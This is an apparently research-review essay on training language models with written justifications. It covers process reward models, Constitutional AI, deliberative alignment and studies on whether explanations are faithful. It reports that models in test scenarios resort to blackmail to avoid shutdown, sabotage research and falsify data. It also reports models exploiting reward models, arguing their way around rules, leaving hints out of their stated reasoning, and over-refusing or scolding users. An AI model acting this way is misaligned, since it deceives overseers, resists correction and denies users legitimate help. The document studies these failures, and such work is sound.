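Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, asked a reasoning model to check solutions from PRM800K step by step. They kept 1,000 of its outputs that followed the required format, stayed under a length limit and matched the human label on every step. These filters did not check the reasons, so a verifier's text could misdescribe a step and still pass, as long as it ended in the right verdict. They acknowledge in a footnote that "Spurious chains may still exist."

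The resulting verifier nevertheless beat one that output only scores by up to 8 points of F1 on *ProcessBench*. Both started from the same model, but the score-only verifier had trained on 712,000 step labels, while the other had trained on about 8,000. Without such training, changing a few words of a verifier's prompt could move its F1 by 3 or 4 points.

Requirements vary across other projects. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a written rubric much like PRM800K's, in which a good step must be correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful, while a redundant one is rated only "OK". *PRISM* allows a note of up to 12 words per step. *GenPRM* (2025) has the verifier reason and run code, which makes part of the justification checkable.

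*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier to reason in writing, judge every step and then judge the final outcome, but rewards only the outcome verdict. It still uses the step verdicts at test time. The paper argues that if predicting the outcome depends on tracking which steps are valid, the reward will favour honest checking of steps. That condition seems least likely to hold on olympiad problems, where many right answers follow faulty steps.

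*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether the reasons help. The researchers had a model check each solution 16 times, took a majority vote on every step and kept one check that matched the vote. They trained one verifier to write the reasons and verdicts from these checks, and another to write only the verdicts. The verifier without reasons was slightly better at finding errors, with an F1 of 67.5 against 65.7.

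The order reversed when the verifiers supplied the reward for training a model to solve problems. The model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 34.5% to 47.4% with the verifier that wrote reasons and to 44.1% with the one that did not. Rewarding correct final answers instead gave 43.9%. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, but the verifier that wrote reasons led to a higher score on all six. The main reward used only the verifier's final verdict on each solution, so a verifier could be worse at locating errors and still give a better reward.

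Rahman and colleagues also found that a verifier shown the correct answer tended to accept flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong. Training on its verdicts worked less well than training on the majority votes. Human labellers could make the same mistake. The PRM800K labellers saw the correct answer, and the labellers in Uesato's and Zheng's studies also saw a reference solution, but none of these teams compared labels made with and without such help.

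### Current results

Step-level labels still matter for finding errors. When *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared models on *ProcessBench*, the model Zhang and colleagues released in 2025 remained the best overall, and a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to avoid choosing between human labels and estimates by using a symbolic checker to build solutions with a deliberate error in a known place, so the location of the first error is certain.

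These are mostly small, specialised models. General reasoning models were ahead of them by 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on *ProcessBench* with only a prompt. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several newer methods that need no separate step labels, including one that derives step rewards from outcome labels alone.

Using step scores directly as a reward remains risky. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit quirks of the reward model and score higher without reasoning any better. Rahman and colleagues encountered this problem with verifiers that write reasons. They give zero reward to any solution that contains more than one final answer or adds text after the final answer.

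## Reasons written by models under a constitution

A program can check the answer to a word problem, but there is no answer key for questions such as whether an assistant should help someone get into a neighbour's wifi, so developers write down principles, called a constitution, and have a language model apply them. Because the instruction for writing justifications is then a prompt, experiments are far cheaper than with human annotators. A team can change one sentence of the prompt, generate thousands of new justifications and train another copy of the model on them. Most developers write their own constitution, though Bell and colleagues derived one from people's preferences.

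### Critique, revision and comparison

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which often went along with harmful requests. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended a fictitious app. The researchers then prompted the model to identify specific ways its response was harmful, unethical or illegal, among other faults. Its critique was that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers next prompted it to rewrite the response without the harmful content. In its revision, the model strongly advised against the hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and might get the user into legal trouble.

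Each pair of prompts formed one principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them, some general and some about particular harms, and drew one at random for every round of critique and revision. They collected four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful output. They then fine-tuned a model on these prompts and their revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses.

The team left the critiques out of this training data, much as Scheurer and colleagues did with the feedback on summaries. But the revision about the wifi repeats the point of its critique. A model that imitates the revision learns to refuse and to give a reason at the same time, so the method does not separate the effects of the two.

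Bai and colleagues also had models revise their responses without writing a critique first. A reward model trained on human judgments of harmlessness scored both kinds of revision. Revisions that followed a critique scored higher for small models, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large ones. In samples from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the researchers found that the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated claims, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses.

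A large model could therefore improve a response without writing down what was wrong with it, or after writing down something false. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Their test weakens that argument, because a critique that is often wrong and makes little difference is a poor record of why the text changed. However, they scored only the revisions and did not train a separate model on each kind.

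The second stage replaces human judgments of harmlessness with a model's. The model receives two responses, labelled A and B, and a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to A and B become the training targets for a reward model, which also learns from human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

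In one variant, the judging model reasoned in writing before it chose the better response. The reasoning usually named the choice, which pushed the model's probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Training on such confident verdicts made the assistant's responses more extreme, so the team limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With that limit, the assistant seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than one trained without written reasoning.

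The wording of the principles also affected behaviour. After too much training, the assistant scolded users or added stock reassurance to its refusals, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreacting and accusing users. This seemed to help, though they judged the effect only by reading responses.

### Training on reasoning about the rules

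In Constitutional AI, the principles guide the model that writes the training data, but they are not included in the data used to train the assistant. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of the rules and how to reason about them. OpenAI used it for o1 and related models, which write out private reasoning before they answer.

The procedure starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each request, the researchers put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in the prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results. The researchers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the filtered examples, so it has to learn to recall the rules unaided. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that fit the policy.

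In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded message asking for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. In its private reasoning, the model decodes the message, consults the policy and concludes that answering would facilitate wrongdoing. It then refuses in one sentence without giving a reason. This training data therefore has the justification in the private reasoning, whereas Bai and colleagues put it in the response.

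On OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at resisting attempts to trick it, and it refused fewer harmless requests. These comparisons don't show that reasoning about the policy caused the improvement, since the models differed in many other ways, including how much they reasoned before answering.

### A constitution that gives its reasons

Some constitutions are little more than lists of rules, but much of *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), consists of reasons. Askell and colleagues prefer good judgment to strict rules in most cases, and they try to explain the rules they do impose. They want the model to understand the situation well enough to work out the rules itself.

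Askell and colleagues defend this approach partly because they expect a few well-understood rules, combined with judgment, to generalise better than unexplained rules. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when that does not serve the user, might learn to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. That self-image could then affect its behaviour elsewhere.

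The constitution also asks Claude to give safety priority over its broader ethical principles, where safety means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. The stated reason is that training is still imperfect, so a model could end up with harmful values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and fix this. The explanation is meant to help Claude accept the rule and apply it to new cases, but Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow the rule even when it finds the explanation unconvincing or is confident in an argument against it.

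Whether reasons improve behaviour in this way is an empirical question, and Anthropic's own experiments are the main evidence that they do.

### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to those in their tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, and a judge model discarded responses in which the assistant misbehaved. The remaining transcripts, about 10,000 of them (30 million tokens), all showed the assistant declining the bad act, but training on them lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's reward model was even less effective.

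Next, the researchers had the model write its responses with a few sentences added to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. They deleted the added sentences before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Six versions of the added text dealt with deferring to people, transparency, social norms, honesty, uncertainty and how to object to unjust rules. The most effective version combined all six themes and produced the drop to about 3%.

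In one sample written without added instructions, the assistant works through its goals and declines to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In another, written under the combined prompt, it considers falsifying performance data and lists its ethical obligations first. Even the dataset written without added instructions contained some moral reasons, so the two datasets differ in how much ethical reasoning they contain.

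The second sample also repeats its instructions. The prompt described the model as "deeply opposed to deception" and committed to operating transparently within established rules. In its response, the assistant calls itself "explicitly opposed to deception" and says it must operate transparently within the same kind of rules. Kutasov and colleagues removed the prompt before training, but much of its content remained in the responses the model learned to imitate. Part of the benefit may therefore come from teaching the model these commitments, whether or not it learned to reason from them.

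The responses may differ in other ways too. Under the combined prompt, the assistant also plans to document the problem, object openly and use proper channels, which gives the trained model an alternative to misbehaving. More transcripts written under the better prompts might have survived filtering, so Kutasov and colleagues repeated some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and found similar results. This rules out the number of transcripts as the explanation, but not their length, tone or proposed course of action.

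Another of their prompts told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Placing this prompt before well-behaved responses during training lowered misbehaviour further. So the context in which a model sees good conduct can matter, as well as the reasons given for it.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Training a model on scenarios that closely resemble a test can improve its score without improving its conduct elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences cut off more than 10% of network capacity without human approval. The assistant declines to name a new limit, explaining that the decision depends on details of the grid it doesn't know and belongs to the operations teams, executives and perhaps regulators.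 It suggests speeding up approvals and automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

To produce such transcripts, Claude took one section of the constitution at a time, invented a difficult situation and wrote the user's message, then revised the message to be more realistic. Claude next wrote a first response, using a prompt that encouraged agreement with the constitution, and rewrote it with the relevant section in view. The researchers trained models with and without some of these steps.

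| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Transcripts that decline the bad act | 15% |
| The same, written under the best prompt | about 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice dataset, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice dataset without revised user messages | 2% |
| Advice dataset without the final rewrite | 19% |

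The advice dataset worked as well as the largest set of tempting scenarios, with about 1/28 of the tokens. It also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of conduct. The model can't have improved merely by copying familiar situations, because the assistant in this data only talks to a user, while the assistant in the test acts on its own with tools.

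The dataset nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, but it barely helped without the final rewrite, even though the prompt for the first response already included part of the constitution. The instruction for the final step was to bring the whole response into line with the constitution, so the rewrite could change the advice as well as the reasons for it. In the power grid example, leaving the decision to people is itself the behaviour that scores well on the tests.

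Kutasov and colleagues use "the model's reasoning" to mean the text that the user sees. They turned off private reasoning in all of these datasets, so their results concern the visible justification, whereas the method used for o1 trains private reasoning.

The model's written reasoning changed along with its conduct. Before the training, a model that chose blackmail often discussed the ethics, called the case a grey area and then put its assigned goal first. In a sample response after the advice training, the model considers five options, rejects blackmail as coercion for self-preservation and accepts the shutdown as the company's legitimate decision. Ethical language alone does not guarantee good conduct, since the blackmailing models used it too.

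Kutasov and colleagues also taught reasons through documents instead of conversations. They generated texts that resemble ordinary web pages about Claude's constitution, and stories in which an AI behaves admirably and the narrator explains why. Training on a large set of these documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers don't know which features of the stories are necessary, and any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked. They also found that a model trained this way answers differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. It can learn the constitution's reasons as facts about a character without fully adopting them as its own.

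### The same rules with three motivations

Khursheed and colleagues varied the reasons more narrowly. Their three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b share rules against harm, dishonesty and gaming evaluations, and preferences for America and for six cheeses common there. One constitution gives no motivation, one gives an assigned motivation, and one gives a patriotic motivation. The patriotic version presents even the rule against harm as a way to serve the nation, on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

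Each model first trained on 25 million tokens of documents about its constitution. It then learned from its own answers, written with the constitution in the prompt, and finally from reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. When the researchers asked the models to choose between Époisses and Monterey Jack, all three picked Monterey Jack. Their explanations differed:

| Constitution | Explanation for preferring Monterey Jack | Harmful actions in fictional scenarios |
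|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | It is mild and melts beautifully | 6.5% |
| Assigned rules | The constitution assigns this preference | 9.6% |
| Patriotic rationale | It keeps money and jobs in America | 3.7% |
| None (original gpt-oss-20b) | – | 2.4% |

The model trained on rules alone had no official reason to give for its cheese preference, so it cited taste, even though its constitution had told it not to. Its explanation sounds the most natural of the three, but the preference came from training on a list.

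The other two models explained themselves as their constitutions prescribed, and their training directly rewarded this. Both constitutions end with a section on how to answer when someone asks the model for its reasons. In each step of reinforcement learning, two of the 58 prompts were questions about the model's reasons, and the judge gave no reward if the model offered a reason other than the official one. The model with rules alone received no such prompts.

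The match between constitution and explanation is therefore good evidence that a developer can choose what a model says about its motives. The judge compared the explanation only with the constitution, so the match is no evidence that those motives guided the model's choices. *Self-CTRL* (2026) instead rewards agreement between the rules a model states and how it responds.

The motivation made little difference to behaviour overall, but the last column of the table shows some variation. Every model except the one with the patriotic rationale was clearly worse than the original. Each constitution had only one training run, so chance could explain the ranking.

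On another test, a judge flagged signs of mild misalignment in 15% of answers from the model with assigned rules, 32.5% from the model with rules alone and 40.5% from the patriotic model, compared with 1% from the original. Most of the patriotic model's flagged answers were political, and after reading them the researchers decided the judge was too strict about pro-American opinions. The three models may therefore differ in how often they express political views, a change in behaviour that has little bearing on their safety.

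The researchers then trained the models to break their rules. In one experiment, they rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the models trained on constitutions gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about the same. The three constitutions again gave similar results, and a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted the training about as well as the others.

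These three models argued in their private reasoning that their rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, is "just a small weapon". The three models did this about equally often, so knowing why a rule exists did not make a model less likely to argue its way around it.

This conflicts with an earlier comparison by Li and colleagues (2026). According to Khursheed and colleagues, that study trained models on either bare rules or the same rules with the values behind them, and found that including the values made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to break it. Li and colleagues did not reward the models for breaking the rules, which may explain the different result. Khursheed and colleagues also cite Cho and colleagues (2026) as evidence that documents about a constitution shape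 how a model generalises from later training, but that finding concerns the constitution as a whole, not its reasons in particular.

### Smaller tests that change only the reasons

In the advice dataset, the final rewrite could change both the recommendation and the justification. A cleaner test would change only the justification. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports an experiment close to this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. The training data consists of answers to everyday questions about food, clothing, pets and pests. In one version, the answers give reasons based on animal suffering. In another, a model kept the practical recommendation but replaced those reasons with ordinary practical ones.

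The model trained on reasons about suffering showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts, and it still answered coding questions normally. The content of the justifications therefore changed what the model wrote. But the judge scored how much concern each response expressed, so a model that had learned only to mention animal suffering would score well even if its recommendations stayed the same. A similar experiment on self-preservation has the same weakness, because its judge gave credit for self-preserving reasoning as well as for actions.

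Their simplest experiment does measure an action, which is putting the final answer in a box. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with boxed final answers and checked whether it would also box its answers to other questions. After training on these solutions alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each training response also stated "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate rose to 94.5%. The added sentence worked wherever it appeared among the first five sentences of a response.

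That sentence states a policy and gives no reason for it, as de la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge. Once the model has written it, boxing the answer is also the consistent way to continue. More awkwardly, when they replaced the policy with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" as a control, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, and they have no explanation for this. So an improvement after adding reasons does not by itself show that the content of the reasons caused it. Anyone repeating the work on blackmail would need a version with irrelevant text of the same length.

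*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that contain a refusal, a reason for not complying, or both. Models that learned from reasons alone wrongly refused fewer requests that merely sound harmful, both after fine-tuning and when the examples were only in the prompt. Examples with an explicit refusal led to more wrong refusals even when they also included a reason. Reasons tailored to the request worked especially well. Here the form of the justification clearly affected decisions, though the benefit seems to come as much from omitting the stock refusal as from including a reason.

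### Why the results may differ

The most important difference between the two larger studies is probably how the reasons reached the model. Kutasov and colleagues put the reasons next to the decision in the response that the model imitated. Khursheed and colleagues mostly kept the two apart. When their model wrote its training answers, they prompted it to consult the constitution in private and leave the analysis out of the final answer. The judge later gave no reward to an answer that cited the model's rules or values unless the user had asked why. A model trained this way has fewer opportunities to connect a visible reason with an action. The separation was incomplete, though, because the training documents discussed both reasons and actions, and the private reasoning often mentioned the rules.

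The reasons also differed in quality. Respect for privacy is a familiar reason not to blackmail someone and appears often in the ordinary text models are trained on, while the competitiveness of American AI is a strange reason not to help with a violent crime. Khursheed and colleagues chose it as a test case, and a more natural value might have had a larger effect. But the patriotic model took the fewest harmful actions of the three, so there is no sign that the strange reason did harm.

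People may also be poor judges of which reasons will generalise. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained models on one value at a time. They then measured how training on one value affected another. If a is the model's score on the second value before training and a′ its score afterwards, the effect is

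G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) when the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a when it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5 because it closes half of the remaining gap to 1. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted this effect, with a correlation of 0.05. Measures based on the model's internal activity while it applied the values had correlations of up to 0.45. Two values with similar descriptions may therefore have quite different effects in training. Liu and colleagues studied short descriptions of values, but the same caution seems reasonable for the reasons behind those values.

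Wording can still matter a good deal. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote 12 constitutions that describe the same attitude to risk. The target is the formula

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where u is the value of gaining x dollars. For an agent with this attitude, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38, so it should accept a certain $40 instead but refuse a certain $5. Some constitutions described the model's character ("I am risk-averse"), while others gave it procedures to follow whenever it made a decision about resources. Descriptions of character worked better in all four models tested. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

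However, the amount of training and the choice of model mattered more than most details of the text. After training, two Gemma models of different sizes behaved almost exactly as they did with the constitution in the prompt. Two Qwen models improved much less, although they followed the constitution just as well when it was in the prompt. A null result from gpt-oss-20b alone might therefore be due more to that model than to reasons in general.

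Size is a less convincing explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 is presumably much larger than gpt-oss-20b, but de la Fuente and Conmy found clear effects in models with four billion parameters, though on simpler behaviours. The models' starting rates may matter more. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%, which left plenty of room for improvement, while the original gpt-oss-20b started at 2.4% on its version of the test, which left almost none.

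The studies also differ in which model wrote the training text. Khursheed's model wrote its own answers for the second stage of training, while De la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or the small model itself rewrite the same responses to make the reasons more explicit. GPT-4.1's rewrites had stronger effects on behaviour but caused a larger drop in the small model's accuracy on difficult science questions. Text by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, but text by a larger model from the small model's own family did not, so the drop seems to depend on how unfamiliar the text is to the model trained on it.

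Later training that rewarded the opposite behaviour can explain only part of the disagreement, because Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between the motivations even before that stage. Later training does affect how long a constitution's effect lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived further reinforcement learning, but this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a model that had learned a philosophy of impermanence intended to make it less self-interested. They found that further training on harmless, unrelated examples could erase the learned behaviour while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

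## Whether explanations track the behaviour they describe

A justification written by a person gives, at best, that person's reasons, so a model that imitates it perfectly may still misreport how it reached its own answer. In the example of the man cooking at a stove, a model that reacts only to the word "sleeping" can still produce the explanation that nobody can cook and sleep at once, which is true but doesn't describe how the model decided.

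Training could also make that account true by changing how the model decides. If a model learns to compare the premise with the hypothesis because the justifications in its training data do so, its explanation becomes accurate without any change in wording. Training can also change the explanations while leaving the decisions much the same, as happened with the three constitutions that gave different motivations for the same rules.

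Training can bring a model's explanations and behaviour into agreement by changing either one, and which change is better depends on the purpose. A developer who wants a model to act on good reasons needs its behaviour to change to match its explanations, while someone inspecting a model needs the explanations to match the behaviour, even when the behaviour is bad. A single measurement of how well the two agree can't show which of them changed.

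### Explanations that give away the output

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to apply the simulator test to free-text explanations while correcting for explanations that simply reveal the output. An explanation "leaks" if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. Most human justifications in e-SNLI and CoS-E leak, as Camburu's and Rajani's results had already suggested.

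For each item, let a be 1 if the simulator predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation together, and 0 if it fails. Let b be the same for the input alone. Then

LAS₁ = average of (a − b) over explanations that leak,

LAS₀ = average of (a − b) over explanations that do not leak,

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

Suppose eight of ten explanations leak, meaning they give away the output. For these eight, the simulator is right five times without the explanation and eight times with it, so LAS₁ is 3/8, or 0.375. For the other two, it is right once without the explanation and never with it, so LAS₀ is −0.5. The explanations raise the simulator's overall accuracy from 60% to 80%, but only the leaking ones help. LAS is the average of LAS₁ and LAS₀, about −0.06.

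Hase and colleagues trained T5 models on human justifications in four designs. The table shows LAS in percentage points and the simulator's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation.

| Source of the text | LAS, e-SNLI | Accuracy, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | Accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 4.3 | 98.4% | 14.7 | 90.1% |
| One model, explaining without its label | −15.8 | 93.7% | −7.1 | 81.1% |
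| One model, explaining its predicted label | 4.3 | 99.97% | −1.3 | 92.3% |
| Explanation first, then a label | 0.6 | 93.9% | 3.8 | 82.2% |
| An explanation for every possible label, then a choice | 6.7 | 99.8% | 10.3 | 88.5% |

On CoS-E, the model that explained its predicted label was easier to simulate than the human writers, but the correction removed the whole benefit. The design in the last row came close to the human scores on both datasets. The e-SNLI scores are uncertain, with margins of more than four points for the two best designs. The leaking and non-leaking groups have equal weight, so even a few non-leaking explanations determine half of the score.

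Even a high LAS doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, because the simulator predicts the output only for the input that the explanation is about. If the model that reacts to "sleeping" explains that cooking requires being awake, the explanation may well help a simulator predict "contradiction", but the test wouldn't show that the word "sleeping" caused the output.

Crowd workers' ratings of these explanations were barely related to their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) scores, and the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. A team that keeps only highly rated justifications may therefore be selecting for text that reveals the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to learn from human justifications because the models focus on this leaked information and neglect the rest.

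They also tried training models directly to give explanations that helped a simulator predict the model's answer, with a penalty for explanations that leaked that answer. For one CoS-E model, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. But only one of the four changes in LAS under the more stable training method was statistically significant.

### Labels and explanations that depend on the same words

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) sets a weaker requirement, that a model's label and explanation depend on the same parts of the input. If they don't, the explanation can't be faithful. The paper tests this on T5 models trained on e-SNLI and CoS-E to write a label and an explanation in one output.

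In the first test, they added random noise to the numerical representation of every input word and checked whether labels and explanations broke down at the same noise level. They scored explanations by

quality = A(input and explanation) − A(input),

where A is the accuracy of a separate model at finding the correct answer. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. With a noise variance of up to 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave a valid reason. At 20, it gave no usable answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Labels and explanations failed at similar levels on all the datasets.

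The second test measured how sensitive each output was to each input word. The importance of word i to the label is

I(i) = Σ ‖∂s_k / ∂x_i‖₁,

where x_i is the word's numerical representation, s_k is the model's score for output word k, and the sum runs over the words of the label. Summing over the words of the explanation gives the importance of word i to the explanation. The researchers masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words most important to one output, retrained the model and checked the other output. Masking these words did more damage than masking random ones, in both directions.

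The models passed both tests, but Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that passing is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test is also fairly easy to pass, since a model that can only produce gibberish will get both the label and the explanation wrong. The masking test is more informative, though a word such as "sleeping" can influence both outputs without appearing in the explanation as a cause.

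Wiegreffe and colleagues also report a result that e-SNLI's instructions may explain. When a model already had the human justification, adding the original input raised its accuracy by almost six points on CoS-E v1.0 but by only one on e-SNLI. They attribute the small gain on e-SNLI to its request for self-contained justifications, though the dataset's stock phrases would have the same effect.

### Predicting answers to other questions

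A counterfactual test is harder to pass because the explanation has to be informative about inputs the model has not yet answered. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this by

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the simulator's accuracy on related questions with or without the explanation. An increase from 70% to 76% is a gain of 0.2, because the explanation corrected a fifth of the simulator's mistakes.

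The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations corrected between 11% and 37% of the simulators' mistakes, depending on the model. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger, so they contained some information specific to the model that wrote them.

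For 5% to 15% of the pairs, though, the explanation led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. In most of the tests examined, misleading explanations were not especially common when a sensitive characteristic changed. In the income questions, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the person's education changed, and no more likely than usual when sex or race did.

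Another common method is to insert a hint about the answer and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as part of the evidence that explanations sometimes systematically leave out what determined a decision. The two kinds of result are compatible because an explanation can help with ordinary variations of a question and still omit an embarrassing influence such as a user's hint.

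Measures of faithfulness can also disagree about the same text. In their August 2026 comparison of explanations in prompts, Dhaini and colleagues scored explanations that four models had written themselves, using two published methods. One method averages three checks:

- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model generates from it
- whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support another one
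- whether the model recognises that it lacks information once important keywords are missing from the input

The other method uses only a version of the second check. The two gave conflicting verdicts on about half of the explanations.

Some of this conflict may come from the scoring. Dhaini and colleagues counted the top quarter of explanations as faithful under the first method, whatever their absolute scores. If the second method accepted three quarters of the same explanations, the two methods would disagree on at least half of them. The rewriting test also has a more basic limitation. Rewriting an explanation and feeding it back tests whether a model follows the text it is given, so the original explanation could still have misreported the original decision.

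Using the explanations that either method rated most faithful in the prompt raised average accuracy by about one percentage point compared with a random choice, while using the least faithful lowered it by about four. The effects varied widely. On grade-school mathematics, the explanations that the second method rated most faithful raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B by 37 points and lowered that of Mistral 7B by 41.

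Accuracy also varied with the source of the explanations. On ECQA, it averaged 79.1% when the examples had no explanations, 77.3% with human justifications, 75.3% with the models' own explanations and 79.9% with explanations by GPT-4o mini. These figures measure how useful the explanations were, which is a poor guide to their faithfulness here. The examples came from questions the model had got wrong, and the researchers had it explain the correct answers, so its explanations justified answers it had not chosen.

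### Training a model to report what a cue did

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on inputs with and without a particular cue and recorded whether its answer changed. They then trained the model to give these records as its explanations, rather than reasons that someone thought were good.

In the first task, the cue was a hint, such as "Hint: A", added to a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training question asks how the answer would change if the hint were removed, and the target explanation is that it would change to B. The second task used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the cue was an added instruction that framed the story. In the third task, the cue was a description of the user's role, such as a teacher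 of adult health classes. The model had to predict whether it would still comply with or refuse the user's request.

Learning to explain also changes a model's ordinary answers. The target explanations describe the original model, so they can become outdated during training. To limit this, Guo and colleagues minimised

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))].

The first term penalises the model for giving a low probability to the target explanation e after the question q. The second, behavioural term is weighted by the constant λ. It uses KL to measure how far the model's current probabilities p for answers y to ordinary inputs x have moved from the original model's probabilities p₀. KL is zero if the two are identical.

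The term reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. In the hint task, for example, the trained model might answer B both with and without the hint. The explanation recorded for the original model, that the answer changes to B, would then not be faithful to the trained model.

Although the training data described only the original model, the trained model's explanations more often matched its own current behaviour when the two models' behaviour called for different explanations. This happened in 79% of such cases for hints, 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Across the whole hint task, 88% of the explanations matched the trained model's current behaviour and 78.5% matched the original model's.

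Without the behavioural term, the result reversed, and the model's explanations matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. Its answers had also drifted much further from the original model's. During training on hints, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's about 54% of the time, compared with about 86% when the term was included.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the trained model's new behaviour was simply easier to describe by training a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to explain it. The copy's explanations matched the first model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, well below the 88% for the first model's own explanations. The main result also held for four other models, including the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

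### How outdated labels can still work

Guo and colleagues propose that the target explanations have to stay close enough to the model's current behaviour throughout training. In one experiment, they generated new targets from the current model at every training step and made some deliberately wrong. The model's explanations fit its current behaviour better than its original behaviour when at least 70% of the targets were right, but became inaccurate for both when 60% or fewer were. In all of these runs, the model's answers matched the original model's only about half the time, so how closely its behaviour matched the targets mattered more than how closely it matched the original model's.

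The target explanations could also come from a different model. The researchers replaced Qwen's targets with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another developer, while still keeping Qwen's answers close to their original form. The two models' targets agreed on only 53% of examples, yet Qwen's explanations matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's. Accuracy fell from 88% with Qwen's targets to 69% with Llama's. One set of explanations might therefore serve several models that behave similarly, though with some loss of accuracy.

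The 53% figure is hard to reconcile with a 70% threshold. The experiment with deliberate errors used a learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) five times as high as usual, because wrong targets did little harm at the normal rate. The threshold probably applies only to that setting.

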